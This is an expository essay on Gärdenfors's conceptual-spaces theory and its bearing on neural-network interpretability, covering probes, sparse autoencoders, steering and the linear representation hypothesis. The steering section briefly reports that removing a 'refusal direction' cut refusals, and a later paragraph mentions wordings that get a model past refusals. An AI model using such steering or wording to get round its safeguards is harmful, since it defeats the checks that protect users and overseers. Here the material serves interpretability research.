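# Gärdenfors's conceptual level between symbols and neural networks, and its use for interpretability

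## Symbols, networks and the problem of reading a trained model

Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University in Sweden, proposed the conceptual level as a layer of geometric description between the symbols of logic and language and the connections of a neural network. Today's neural networks can classify pictures and write text, but nobody, including the engineers who train them, can explain in ordinary terms how they do most of this. Interpretability research tries to find out. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) count Gärdenfors's theory among the precedents for the geometric view of meaning that this research now takes. Whether the conceptual level would help anyone understand a trained network depends on what the symbolic and neural descriptions leave out.

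### One apple, two descriptions

Suppose a system has to decide whether the thing on the table is an apple. On the symbolic picture, it holds sentences in an internal language, such as RED(x), ROUND(x) and HAS-STEM(x), and two rules: if x is red and round and has a stem, then x is an apple; if x is an apple, then x is edible. It matches its sentences to the first rule and adds APPLE(x), then uses the second rule to derive EDIBLE(x). None of these steps depends on what the symbols mean, so if RED were replaced with Q17 throughout, the system would still reach the same conclusions in the same order.

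Newell and Simon defined this picture in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which are arrangements of symbols; and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can act on the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Newell and Simon conjectured that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", in people as much as in machines. They meant this as an empirical claim and allowed that it might be false.

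A symbolic system is easy to read because anyone can print the rules it used to classify an object as an apple. But in *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, Gärdenfors objects that the symbolic approach takes its predicates as given, without modelling the basic concepts they name or explaining where new concepts come from and how existing ones change with experience. If a rule for apples uses the predicate RED(x), some other process must first perceive that the object is red. The rule is also brittle, since it excludes green apples and can include tomatoes.

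In the connectionist picture, a neural network makes the same decision without using sentences. The network consists of many simple units, each with an activity value, and connections between them, each with a strength called its weight. A unit multiplies each activity value it receives by the weight of the connection and adds up the results. If three units with activity values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 feed into a fourth through weights of 1.0, −2.0 and 0.4, the fourth receives 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7. A simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero, then converts this total into the fourth unit's own activity value. Activity spreads in this way from the input units, one for the brightness of each pixel, through layers of "hidden" units to an output unit for "apple".

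A training program, rather than a person, sets a neural network's weights. The usual method is backpropagation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry explains with a network that sorts photographs of faces. The same method works for apples. The weights start at random values. The program gives the network a photograph, compares the output with the photograph's label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the label. After perhaps hundreds of thousands of rounds, the network may sort photographs that were not in the training set.

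The network stores what it has learned about apples in its weights, with no explicit rule about stems. As it turns pixels into an answer, it forms patterns of activity across many units. The encyclopedia's example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. NETtalk developed one characteristic pattern of activity for vowels and another for consonants, each spread over all the hidden units, rather than a single unit for each.

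Some connectionists hold that the brain is a neural network and also, at a more abstract level of description, a symbol processor. Radical connectionists would drop symbols altogether. Gärdenfors treats symbols and neural networks as complementary levels of description and argues that a level between them is missing.

### What an activation vector is

When the trained network processes a picture of an apple, every unit in a given layer has an activity value. The list of these values is the activation vector for that picture at that layer. With three units, the vector might be (0.7, 0.0, 1.2), which one could plot as a point in three-dimensional space. With four thousand units, it is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, which nobody can picture, but the same formulas still give distances and angles. A language model produces an activation vector at every layer for every token (a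 word or piece of a word).

These numbers are easy to record, because everything in an artificial network is open to inspection in a way that a brain is not, but they are hard to understand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activation vectors as rich in information about a model's computations but opaque to a human reader as lists of raw numbers. Training rewards the right output but does not label the intermediate values, so nothing indicates what a value of 0.83 on unit 2,107 means. Gärdenfors had noticed this difficulty in the much smaller networks of the 1990s. We may know that a network categorises its input correctly and still be unable to describe what it represents, and he saw no general method for finding what the dimensions mean.

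The standard reason for not reading a network one unit at a time is that many units respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). In Inception v1, an image classifier, a single unit responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars, so a reader cannot tell from a high value on that unit which of the two is in the picture.

### Probes, directions, sparse autoencoders and steering

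Researchers have therefore built tools that work on whole activation vectors. A **probe** is a simple model trained to predict a labelled property from these vectors. To test a layer for information about redness, a researcher collects its vectors for a thousand pictures of fruit, labels each picture red or not red, and fits a weighted sum of the activity values that separates the two groups. If the sum also sorts new pictures correctly, the layer contains that information.

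How accurately a probe reads a model can depend heavily on the labels the experimenter chooses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a language model that had learned only from records of games of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99 per cent accurate. The model contained the information about the board, but in terms that the experimenters had not at first thought to try.

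A **concept direction** is an arrow in the space of activation vectors along which a concept varies. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so a single arrow represents the change from male to female. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes a method for image networks called testing with concept activation vectors. Researchers collect examples of a concept, such as striped things, and a set of random counterexamples. They then find the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activation vectors and take the arrow perpendicular to it. Concept directions are less reliable than the "king" and "queen" example suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, had an accuracy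 of 75 per cent on one analogy test and under 30 per cent on a larger one.

Probes and concept directions both require somebody to name the concept in advance. A **sparse autoencoder** does not. It is a second, smaller piece of machinery that learns to rebuild each activation vector h as a sum of a few arrows from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the arrows, the f's are their strengths for this input, and "sparse" means that nearly all the f's are zero for any one input. People then look at the inputs that activate a given arrow and try to name what they have in common. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, one such feature responds to words beginning with "w".

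**Steering** means changing the vector h while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of another vector v, so that h becomes h + αv. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. Pierucci and colleagues cite a more consequential case, a direction associated with refusing requests. Removing this direction substantially reduced refusals, and adding it increased them.

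Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret, but recent work disputes this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own neurons give as sparse a description as the autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an open Llama model is active on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread its early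 evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. If these results hold, a reader would have thousands of labels for every layer, which is a real gain over thousands of bare numbers, but the labels would not show how the things they describe relate to one another.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind most of these tools stands one assumption, which its users call the linear representation hypothesis: neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activation vectors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) puts it as a sum. If an input involves concepts C₁ to Cₙ, and each concept has its own vector c₁ to cₙ, then the activation vector is

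h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The vector for a red apple on a plate would be roughly the sum of a red vector, an apple vector and a plate vector. This assumption would explain why a weighted sum can detect redness and why adding a vector can insert a concept. A network can also represent more concepts than it has units, because a high-dimensional space can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of storable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover them.

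How much of the linear representation hypothesis is true depends on the version. The strong version covers all the features a network uses, and Lee and colleagues list findings that contradict it. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle rather than along a direction. The weak version covers only some features. It is hard to refute but has almost no content, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in what they count as the same representation.

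Lee and colleagues propose to make the claim testable by specifying the model, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs. The feature is then linearly represented if, for some matrix W and offset b, Wh + b predicts its value with an average error no greater than a tolerance ε chosen beforehand. In this form, the hypothesis holds in some cases and fails in others, and the pattern is not yet well understood. In two language models, the relation between a country and its capital, which training text mentions constantly, was linear, but the rarer relation between a company and its chief executive was not. The mathematical arguments for linearity apply to a network's last layer, while experimenters repeatedly find the cleanest directions in the middle layers.

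Steering is uneven in the same way. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions can shift between layers or languages, and they are rarely exactly perpendicular, so steering along one may affect another. Even a correct list of directions also does not by itself show which ones belong together, which matters for Gärdenfors. For example, it does not show that red and green are competing values of colour, while red and round do not compete.

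### Present, used, understood

Detecting redness in a layer with a probe does not by itself show that the network thinks in terms of redness, though the inference is easy to make. We need to answer three different questions before drawing that conclusion.

One question is whether the information is present, which is all that probes can test. If someone trains the apple network on photographs from kitchens and orchards, a probe of a hidden layer may well detect whether a photograph was taken indoors, simply because indoor light leaves traces in the pixels that survive into the layer.

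Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention. A researcher can shift the vector along the indoor direction, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the output for "apple" changes. If it doesn't, that shift gives no evidence that the network relies on what the probe found. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses finding information in a network with showing that the network uses it. Their definition separates the two by counting a feature as used only if changing its representation produces the corresponding change in the model's behaviour.

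The remaining question is whether we can say what the representation means. Pierucci and colleagues point out that answering the other two questions does not guarantee an answer to this one. We might know where a representation is, when it is active and what happens when someone alters it, and still lack words for the distinction it encodes. Even a confident label may be wrong, because any set of examples fits more than one concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address the problem directly with two language models. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. The descriptions read well and become more informative with training, but the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly require the descriptions to be faithful.

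Every tool in this section requires choosing a level at which to describe the network. A description in terms of single neurons and weights is complete and precise but hard to understand. Words such as "refusal" or "apple" are easy to understand, though they may poorly match what happens inside the network. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks down into components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now gives more weight to near-term safety work and to describing models "at different levels of abstraction". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar retreat from full reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind in December 2025. Neither change settles which levels of description are useful for reading a trained network, or whether there is a good one between the neuron and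 the word.

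## The three-level proposal and what it claims

Gärdenfors argues for a level between the neuron and the word, largely by elimination. He says cognitive science aims both to explain how people and other animals think and to build artificial systems that can carry out similar tasks. Both goals require a model of how a system holds information. In *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, a 1997 chapter, he argues that symbols fail at some of what such a model must do, that neural networks fail at other parts, and that geometry can fill the gap. A conceptual space has a small number of quality dimensions, such as hue or weight, which fall into domains, such as colour. An object is a point in the space, and closer points represent more similar objects. *Conceptual Spaces* (Gärdenfors, 2000) presents the theory at book length as a bridge between the symbolic and connectionist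 approaches.

### The case against symbols alone

Suppose a robot that reasons in symbols moves an apple from a table to a bowl. From its rule for moving things, it can deduce that the apple is now in the bowl, but not that the apple is still red or that the door is still shut. This is the frame problem. A programmer can add a sentence for each fact that each action leaves unchanged, but a robot with 100 actions and 500 facts could need nearly 50,000 of them. Gärdenfors attributes the problem to a failure to keep domains apart. If location and colour are separate domains, moving the apple changes its location but not its colour, and the programmer doesn't need to add a sentence to say so.

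Gärdenfors claims only that this points towards a solution, and he is right to be cautious. Putting an apple in a hot oven changes its place and soon its temperature, colour and texture, so somebody still has to work out which domains affect which. A programmer could also get some of the same benefit without any geometry by sorting ordinary predicates into domains.

A second complaint concerns where predicates come from. *Three Levels of Inductive Inference* (Gärdenfors, 1992) illustrates it with a method from an AI textbook by Genesereth and Nilsson. A program has to work out which playing cards belong to a class. It receives some cards that belong, some that do not, and a list of predicates it may use (numbered, face, black, red). It keeps every rule, such as "black and numbered", that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, and drops rules that new cards contradict.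 The method works, but much of the induction took place before the program started, when a programmer put "black" on the list and left out "bent" and "played with the left hand".

Mukerjee (2009), in notes on the book *Conceptual Spaces*, reports that chapter 2 uses this point against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who accepted that a purely symbolic mind cannot acquire new basic predicates and concluded that all of them must be innate. That is hard to believe of predicates for things nobody had thought of when humans evolved. Gärdenfors instead proposes that a learner can add a dimension, as children do when they stop confusing the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass. But he admits that this is a much more advanced kind of learning than forming a concept in a space one already has, and he turns to neural networks to explain it. The conceptual level can therefore represent new predicates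 without fully explaining where they come from.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols could get their meaning from anything except other meaningless symbols. Without such a source, understanding them would be like learning a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language. Gärdenfors answers that the symbol RED refers to a region of colour space. He borrows a distinction from the psychologist Stephen Palmer. If the heights of rectangles represent people's ages, with taller rectangles for older people, the heights already have the same order as the ages. Written numerals need a rule of interpretation to convey that order. Points in a colour space are like the rectangles, since orange lies between red and yellow without needing a rule to put it there.

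Gärdenfors says that this solves the grounding problem, which seems too strong. The region for RED explains how RED is related to ORANGE and BLUE, but not why red apples, rather than green ones, end up at points inside it. That requires a system with working perception. Gärdenfors brings in the outside world only when the truth of a statement is in question, but truth is always in question for a robot that picks apples.

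His last complaint is about induction. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a brown shoe, which is neither black nor a raven, seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. Carl Hempel identified this paradox, and Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" raises a similar problem. In logic, "raven" and "non-raven" are equally acceptable predicates, but people generalise readily about ravens and hardly at all about non-ravens. Gärdenfors concludes that something other than logic must determine which predicates are fit for induction, and he proposes that it is the shape of their regions in conceptual space.

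### The case against networks alone

He has fewer complaints about neural networks, one of which is that they learn slowly. In BJKS Podcast's *Peter Gärdenfors*, an interview about the book, he contrasts a network that needs thousands of examples with a child who needs only a couple to learn a new word. He thinks the child can do this because it already perceives the world along certain dimensions. A few examples mark out a region in the space of those dimensions, and the child applies the word to whatever lies between them.

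Language models complicate the comparison, because a trained model can often use an invented word correctly after reading a single definition, though its training required far more text than any child hears. So "slow" still describes how the model acquires its representations, but not what it can do with them afterwards.

His complaint that matters more for interpretability is about the opacity of the networks he encountered in the 1990s. He and Christian Balkenius tried one such network on 44 parasitic wasps, each with twelve measurements and a species name from an entomologist. On the entomologist's advice, they sorted the measurements into five body proportions, four other features of body form and three facts about ecology, with the name as a fourth group. Each group fed its own self-organising map, here a row of units. For each input, training finds the best-matching unit and shifts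 it and its neighbours towards the input, so that similar wasps come to activate neighbouring units. Connections between the rows recorded how likely a unit in one row was to be active, given activity in another. The network could then fill in a wasp's species from its measurements.

With 50 units in each row, the network classified all 44 wasps correctly, though a row that long has enough units to give each wasp its own. With 20 units, it classified 43 correctly. Both results are for the wasps it was trained on, and Gärdenfors said that the network still needed more detailed testing. He argued that even a perfect score may not show what position along a row stands for.

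The example also shows a difficulty for the conceptual level. Each row has a single dimension, and similar wasps lie close together on it. That is much of what Gärdenfors wants from the conceptual level, but the rows are still hard to read. Reducing a network's activity to a few dimensions does not guarantee that a person can name them.

### Two senses of "vector"

Connectionists were describing networks geometrically well before 1997. Paul Churchland treated the activity of each neuron as one dimension of a "state space", and Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski pointed out that similar objects get neighbouring vectors in such a space. Gärdenfors distinguishes these activation vectors from the vectors in a conceptual space. An activation vector has one dimension per neuron and carries noise and irrelevant information left over from the input, and a trained network's measure of distance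 between such vectors is complicated. A conceptual space leaves out the irrelevant information and has a few meaningful dimensions and a simple measure of distance.

Suppose a layer has three units that track how red an object is, how bright the background is, and how round the object is. Real units are usually less tidy. A red apple on a dark table gives (0.7, 0.0, 1.2). The same apple on a white table gives (0.7, 0.9, 1.2), and a greener apple on the dark table gives (0.3, 0.0, 1.2). The activation vectors for the red apple on the two tables are 0.9 apart, while those for the red and greener apples on the dark table are only 0.4 apart. Without the background unit, the two vectors for the red apple are identical, and the greener apple is still 0.4 away. So which things count as most alike can depend on which of the two senses of "vector" is used.

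A function π is needed to turn an activation vector h, with n values, into a conceptual point π(h), with far fewer. Choosing π means deciding which differences to keep and which to treat as noise, and that depends on the question. The background of a photograph is noise to someone sorting apples, but not to someone who wants to know where the photograph was taken. Kaipainen and Hautamäki build this dependence into the theory in *A Perspectivist Approach to Conceptual Spaces*. They split a conceptual space into an "ontospace" with a great many dimensions and a smaller representational space, and make the definition of a concept depend on the perspective someone takes. Probes and sparse autoencoders start from vectors with one dimension per unit, while Gärdenfors's proposal concerns the smaller space that π produces.

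### Slow features of a fast system

Both kinds of vector are supposed to describe the same network, and Gärdenfors relates them by speed. He treats a network as a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states together with a rule for how one state leads to another. Activity spreads between units quickly, while learning changes the weights slowly. In a standard notation, which is not his, x is the activity, W the weights, u the input and ε a small number:

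rate of change of x = F(x, W, u)

rate of change of W = ε · G(x, W)

Gärdenfors writes that connectionism deals with the fast behaviour of a system, and that conceptual and symbolic structures may emerge as slow features of the same system. He does not say which features he means, but a natural reading is that they include lasting relations between activation vectors, such as apples of similar colour always getting neighbouring vectors. The vector for one picture is gone as soon as the next picture arrives, but which pictures get neighbouring vectors depends on the weights W, and so hardly changes from one picture to the next.

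Most language models keep their weights fixed after training, so a researcher could hope to map such facts once and reuse the map. But the argument has a gap where it uses the word "emerge". Fixed weights guarantee a fixed relation between inputs and activation vectors, but not that the relation has few dimensions or separates colour from shape. Researchers have to examine a given network to find out whether its relation has these properties.

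### Levels or perspectives

Gärdenfors calls his three kinds of description "levels", but says they could as well be called "perspectives", because all three may apply to "one and the same system". He contrasts them with Harnad's three kinds of representation: an iconic one that copies the sensory input, a categorical one that keeps only what is needed for sorting things, and a symbolic one that rests on the other two. Gärdenfors took this dependence to mean that Harnad's three were separate systems.

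Not all readers of the book have taken it that way. In a 2005 review, *Peter Gärdenfors, Conceptual Spaces*, Labuschagne says the problem with Harnad's theory was that nobody could explain how a continuous pattern in the brain becomes a set of discrete categories, and that Gärdenfors supplied the mechanism. On this reading, the conceptual level is a stage of processing in the brain between seeing a landscape and naming a tree in it.

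Gärdenfors makes few claims about how real the spaces are. He says that quality dimensions need no "immediate physical realisation", and that describing them as emerging from neural systems involves no commitment to new entities. He cites evidence from the brain, such as the orderly maps of the retina and of sound frequency in the cortex, but regards the theory as primarily a tool for building artificial systems. In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) distinguishes two uses of the dimensions. Someone explaining an animal's behaviour treats them as "theoretical entities" that help to model it, while someone building a robot uses them as the framework for the robot's own representations, with variables for brightness, say, or for the pressure on a mechanical grip.

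This treatment of animals is close to instrumentalism, the view that a theory's terms are tools for organising and predicting observations and need not refer to anything real. The robot's dimensions are as real as any other part of its program, because an engineer put them there. A trained neural network fits neither description well, because it is an artefact but no engineer chose its dimensions.

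His remarks on evolution are also hard to reconcile with a strict instrumentalism. In the 1997 chapter, he writes that the simplest animals can be meaningfully described only at the subconceptual level, that mammals and birds require the conceptual level, and that only humans show clearly symbolic thinking. If the conceptual level were just a way of talking, we could describe a jellyfish that way too, so something about birds must make the description fit them.

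If a conceptual space is only a useful description of a trained network, a researcher succeeds by finding a space that summarises what the network does, for example one in which two fruits are farther apart the less often the network confuses them. Several spaces may do this equally well, and none of them is the right one. Success also means little unless the space has few dimensions because, as Gärdenfors notes, any ranking of the distances between n objects fits into a space of n − 1 dimensions. Fourteen fruits therefore always fit into thirteen dimensions, whatever the network is doing, but it would be interesting if two or three were enough. Even then, the space might not hold for unfamiliar inputs, and researchers might not be able to use it to change the network's behaviour.

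If the network actually uses the space, much more follows. Shifting an activation vector along the hue dimension should move the network's answer from red through orange to yellow and leave its answers about shape alone. The conceptual description should also be able to stand on its own, at least roughly. Let F turn the activation vector h of one layer into the vector F(h) of the next, and let π and π′ reduce the two layers to conceptual points. The description stands on its own if there is some function G such that

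π′(F(h)) = G(π(h))

for every h that the network produces. In words, two activation vectors at the same conceptual point must always lead to the same next conceptual point. With the three apples, this fails if the brightness of the table, which π throws away, affects what the network goes on to conclude about the apple. The condition is too easy to meet on its own, because a π and π′ that send everything to a single point satisfy it. They must also keep whatever the network's answers depend on. Gärdenfors states no such condition, but it gives "structure the system uses" a definite sense, and one that comes in degrees, since the two sides may agree for most inputs and not for all.

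### Do networks suffice?

A connectionist can accept all this and still ask why the extra level is needed, since self-organising maps already arrange information in a few dimensions. Gärdenfors replies that networks without built-in constraints learn similarities "only after excessive training". Engineers can speed up learning by building constraints into the architecture, but this often means adding information about the relevant domains by hand, so the designer has assumed the conceptual level before the network learns anything.

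The wasp network supports his view, since people decided which measurements belonged together and that each map would be a line. Later networks support it less well. *Weekly Readings #18* (2020) describes an experiment by Nautrup and colleagues with a golf-like task. Two particles have masses m₁ and m₂ and charges q₁ and q₂, and the task is to find the angle at which to strike one of them so that it reaches a target. An encoder network receives only the particles' positions over time. Its three output units feed four decoder networks, each of which has to find angles. Two decoders handle cases in which the charges do not interact, and two handle cases in which they do. Training rewards correct angles and penalises every number that the encoder passes on.

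After training, the three units encoded m₁, m₂ and the product q₁q₂, which sets the strength of the electrical force. The decoder that aimed the first particle without interaction used only m₁, and one that aimed the second particle with interaction used m₂ and q₁q₂. In another experiment, agents moved around different planes of a three-dimensional grid, and the three units came to encode the coordinates x, y and z.

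The experimenters did not give the network the concepts of mass or charge. They did choose the number of units and tasks that depend on different variables, which is a strong hint about how to divide up the world. But a penalty on communication contains no physics, and it is a stretch to say it presumes a conceptual level. The Othello model had even less guidance, since it learned the state of the board from game records alone.

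So networks can acquire structure of this kind without a designer who knows the domain, and Gärdenfors's reply does not show that they need a conceptual level to work. According to Mukerjee, Gärdenfors says in the book that for many cognitive processes the scale of neurons is too fine-grained "to be of explanatory or constructive value". A quarter of a century of engineering has counted against the claim about constructive value. The claim about explanatory value has held up better, since researchers who had every weight of the Othello model still had to find the right terms to describe how it represents the board.

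### Two levels, or only one that matters

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, used only two levels in 1988. The lower level consists of units and connections. The upper level consists of symbols for the concepts that people consciously use, and he called it both "symbolic" and "conceptual". In the passages that Gärdenfors quotes, Smolensky places meaning in patterns of activity across many units, but holds that a complete and precise account of mental processes must describe single units and connections. He treats theories stated in symbols as important approximations to what the network does.

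Gärdenfors objects that Smolensky conflates two levels because he adopted the symbolic school's idea of what a concept is. Smolensky wrote that vectors, unlike symbols, lie in a space where some are close together and others far apart, and he wanted a mathematical tool for recovering such vectors from people's judgements of similarity. Gärdenfors regards this space as the missing conceptual level, though Smolensky did not call it that.

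Gärdenfors is right that closeness between vectors is neither a symbol nor a weight, but adding a third level does not answer Smolensky's harder point. If exact laws hold only for units and connections, the conceptual-level prediction G(π(h)) will sometimes differ from π′(F(h)), the conceptual description of what the network actually computes, and only the units will explain why. Researchers interpreting trained networks could accept this for many purposes. It is a bigger problem when they are looking for the exceptions, such as the rare wording that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

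Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, also in 1988, argued that human thought is compositional and neural networks are not, as summarised in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (Lieto, Chella and Frixione, 2017). Thoughts are built out of parts, so anyone who can think that the apple is on the plate can also think that the plate is on the apple. If a network did manage this, Fodor and Pylyshyn thought, it would do so by implementing a system of symbols, as the voltages in a pocket calculator implement arithmetic, and the explanation of thought would still be in terms of symbols.

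An interpretability researcher who believed that a language model merely implements symbols would look for symbols and rules, and would treat any geometry as an implementation detail. Smolensky rejected this view of his own networks. Gärdenfors accepts that humans think in symbols, but he holds that the symbols' meaning depends on the spaces underneath, so the geometry is more than an implementation detail for him. The two views should predict different behavior in borderline cases. A network that applies a rule to the symbol APPLE should treat everything that counts as an apple the same way, while the answers of a network that works with a region should shift gradually as a fruit becomes less like an apple and more like a pear. Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about human minds, and they could be right about those and wrong about a language model, or the reverse.

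### From a common language to a thesis about opaque networks

Lieto and colleagues applied the proposal to cognitive architectures, programs meant to model how a mind works in general, including memory, perception and reasoning. SOAR works with symbols, LEABRA is a neural network, and other architectures combine the two in ways they find mostly ad hoc. They suggest conceptual spaces as a *lingua franca*, a common language that would connect symbols, networks and picture-like representations.

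Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, give an example of why an architecture might need a conceptual level. A whale would be classed as a fish by its typical features, but it is a mammal by definition. DUAL PECCS, a program that Lieto built with other colleagues, stores prototypes and remembered examples in conceptual spaces and definitions in a symbolic knowledge base, and it specifies how the two kinds of categorisation interact. Conceptual spaces can also represent change. An apple that rolls and ripens is represented as a point moving along a path. If the apple disappears behind a box, the system can work out how the path should continue and recognise the apple when it comes out.

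The same three researchers then argue that the proposal can help interpret neural networks. A network that diagnoses a disease is of limited use to a doctor who cannot find out how it reached the diagnosis, and deep networks are harder to explain because they have many more units and weights. Chella and colleagues claim that interpreting a network in terms of conceptual spaces gives "a more abstract and transparent view" of what it is doing. Separately, they describe the theory as "a sort of designing style" for more transparent networks. Only the claim about interpretation helps with a large model that somebody else has already trained.

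They support this by citing Gärdenfors's analysis of self-organising maps and work on radial basis function networks, in which each unit responds to inputs near a stored point. Following the vision researcher Shimon Edelman, they treat the stored points as prototypes. A picture of a Chimera, a lion with a goat's head, would then be about equally far from the lion and goat prototypes, and these distances are more informative than either label.

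But those units were designed to measure distance from a point, so interpreting them geometrically is fairly direct. Most units in a language model do not measure such a distance. Lieto and colleagues themselves call the dimensions of word embeddings "essentially meaningless", in contrast to quality dimensions, and the single coordinates of a language model's activation vectors are often no easier to name. The thesis is least supported for the networks that most need interpreting. Chella and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. They do not recover a conceptual space from the hidden layers of a trained network, or test whether having one helps people understand or predict the network better.

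## Quality dimensions and domains

The smallest part of a conceptual space is the quality dimension, which for Gärdenfors corresponds to one way people judge things to be similar or different. He means "dimension" literally, since each one has a geometry or at least an ordering. Weight is the simplest case, a line that starts at zero and goes on in one direction.

Colour has three dimensions. In *Representing actions and functional properties in conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors describes hue as a circle that runs from red through yellow and green to blue and back to red. Saturation runs from grey to vivid colour and brightness from black to white, so both are lines. The three dimensions together form a spindle. Brightness runs along its axis, saturation is the distance from the axis, and hue is the angle around it. The spindle is lopsided because yellow is closer to white than blue is.

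A natural tone contains harmonics, which are frequencies above its basic one, and tones that share many harmonics sound alike. By this measure, a note is more like the note an octave above it than like any of the notes in between, so pitch has more structure than a straight line from low to high can show. The structure of taste is less settled. One old model puts every taste on the surface of a pyramid whose four corners are salty, sour, sweet and bitter, while other models have more than four basic tastes. Gärdenfors leaves the choice open, but he thinks taste must have some geometry, since a walnut tastes more like a hazelnut than like popcorn.

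All of these dimensions describe perception, and they can differ from what an instrument measures. Wavelengths of light lie on a line, while hues lie on a circle. If an engineer removes the lowest frequency from a complex tone, listeners still hear the pitch of that frequency. Gärdenfors also allows scientific theories their own conceptual spaces. A particle in Newtonian mechanics, for instance, is a point in eight dimensions (three for position, three for force, one each for time and mass). But people perceive mass as distinct from weight only after learning some physics. So a researcher who found that a network represents wavelength would not have shown that it represents hue.

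A quality dimension is also more than a linguist's feature, which a thing usually either has or lacks. Gärdenfors and Löhndorf (2013), in *What is a domain?*, point out that people can tell apart objects of slightly different sizes, and that they use the ratio of diameter to height when they sort cup-like containers. Yes-or-no features explain neither very well. They also borrow an argument from the linguist Ray Jackendoff. If "red" is a bundle of features, one of them must be "coloured", but it is hard to say what the others could be, because nothing recognisable is left of red without the colour.

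### Which dimensions belong together

Gärdenfors defines two dimensions as integral if giving an object a value on one requires giving it a value on the other. A sound with a pitch must have some loudness, and a patch with a hue must have some brightness. Dimensions that are not integral are separable. (*Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) notes that a definition from machine learning uses *separable* in a different sense.) Gärdenfors and Löhndorf define a domain as a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. Hue, saturation and brightness make up the colour domain, and width, depth and height make up ordinary space. A conceptual space consists of one or more domains with a measure of distance. Its domains may still be correlated, as colour and ripeness are in fruit.

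Taken literally, the definition of integral dimensions is too broad. Every patch that has a hue also has a size, yet Gärdenfors and Löhndorf give hue and size as an example of a separable pair. How people behave in laboratory experiments distinguishes integral dimensions from separable ones.

In one test, a person sees squares that are large or small and green or yellow, and reports the size as quickly as possible. The colour stays the same in some rounds and varies in others. If people answer more slowly when the colour varies, they cannot ignore it, and the experimenter classes size and colour as integral. Another test uses only two of the four squares, such as the large green one and the small yellow one, so the colour also indicates the size. If people answer faster than when the colour stayed the same, that is also evidence that the dimensions are integral.

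The definition of a domain requires two dimensions to be either integral or separable, but reaction times differ by degree. Johannesson notes in *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions* that the literature contains few truly integral pairs and that many pairs fall in between. Adults easily separate the brightness of a square from its size, but young children often see that two squares differ without being able to say whether they differ in brightness or size. The same two dimensions may therefore belong to one domain for a child and to two for an adult.

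### Distance and similarity

The grouping matters because it changes how distances add up. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), in *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces*, write the distance between two points x and y within a domain δ as

d_δ(x, y) = √( Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

where the sum runs over the dimensions i of that domain and wᵢ is the weight of each. This is Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line. Between domains there are no such short cuts. The distances within the domains simply add up, each with a weight w_δ of its own:

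d(x, y) = Σ w_δ · d_δ(x, y)

Adding differences in this way gives what psychologists call city-block distance, because a pedestrian in a city with a grid of streets has to walk along both sides of the block. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance,

Sim(x, y) = e^(−c·d(x, y))

where the positive constant c determines how fast. (Hue needs some extra care. Subtracting one angle from another would put two nearly identical reds at 1° and 359° at opposite ends of the scale, so one has to measure the shorter way round.)

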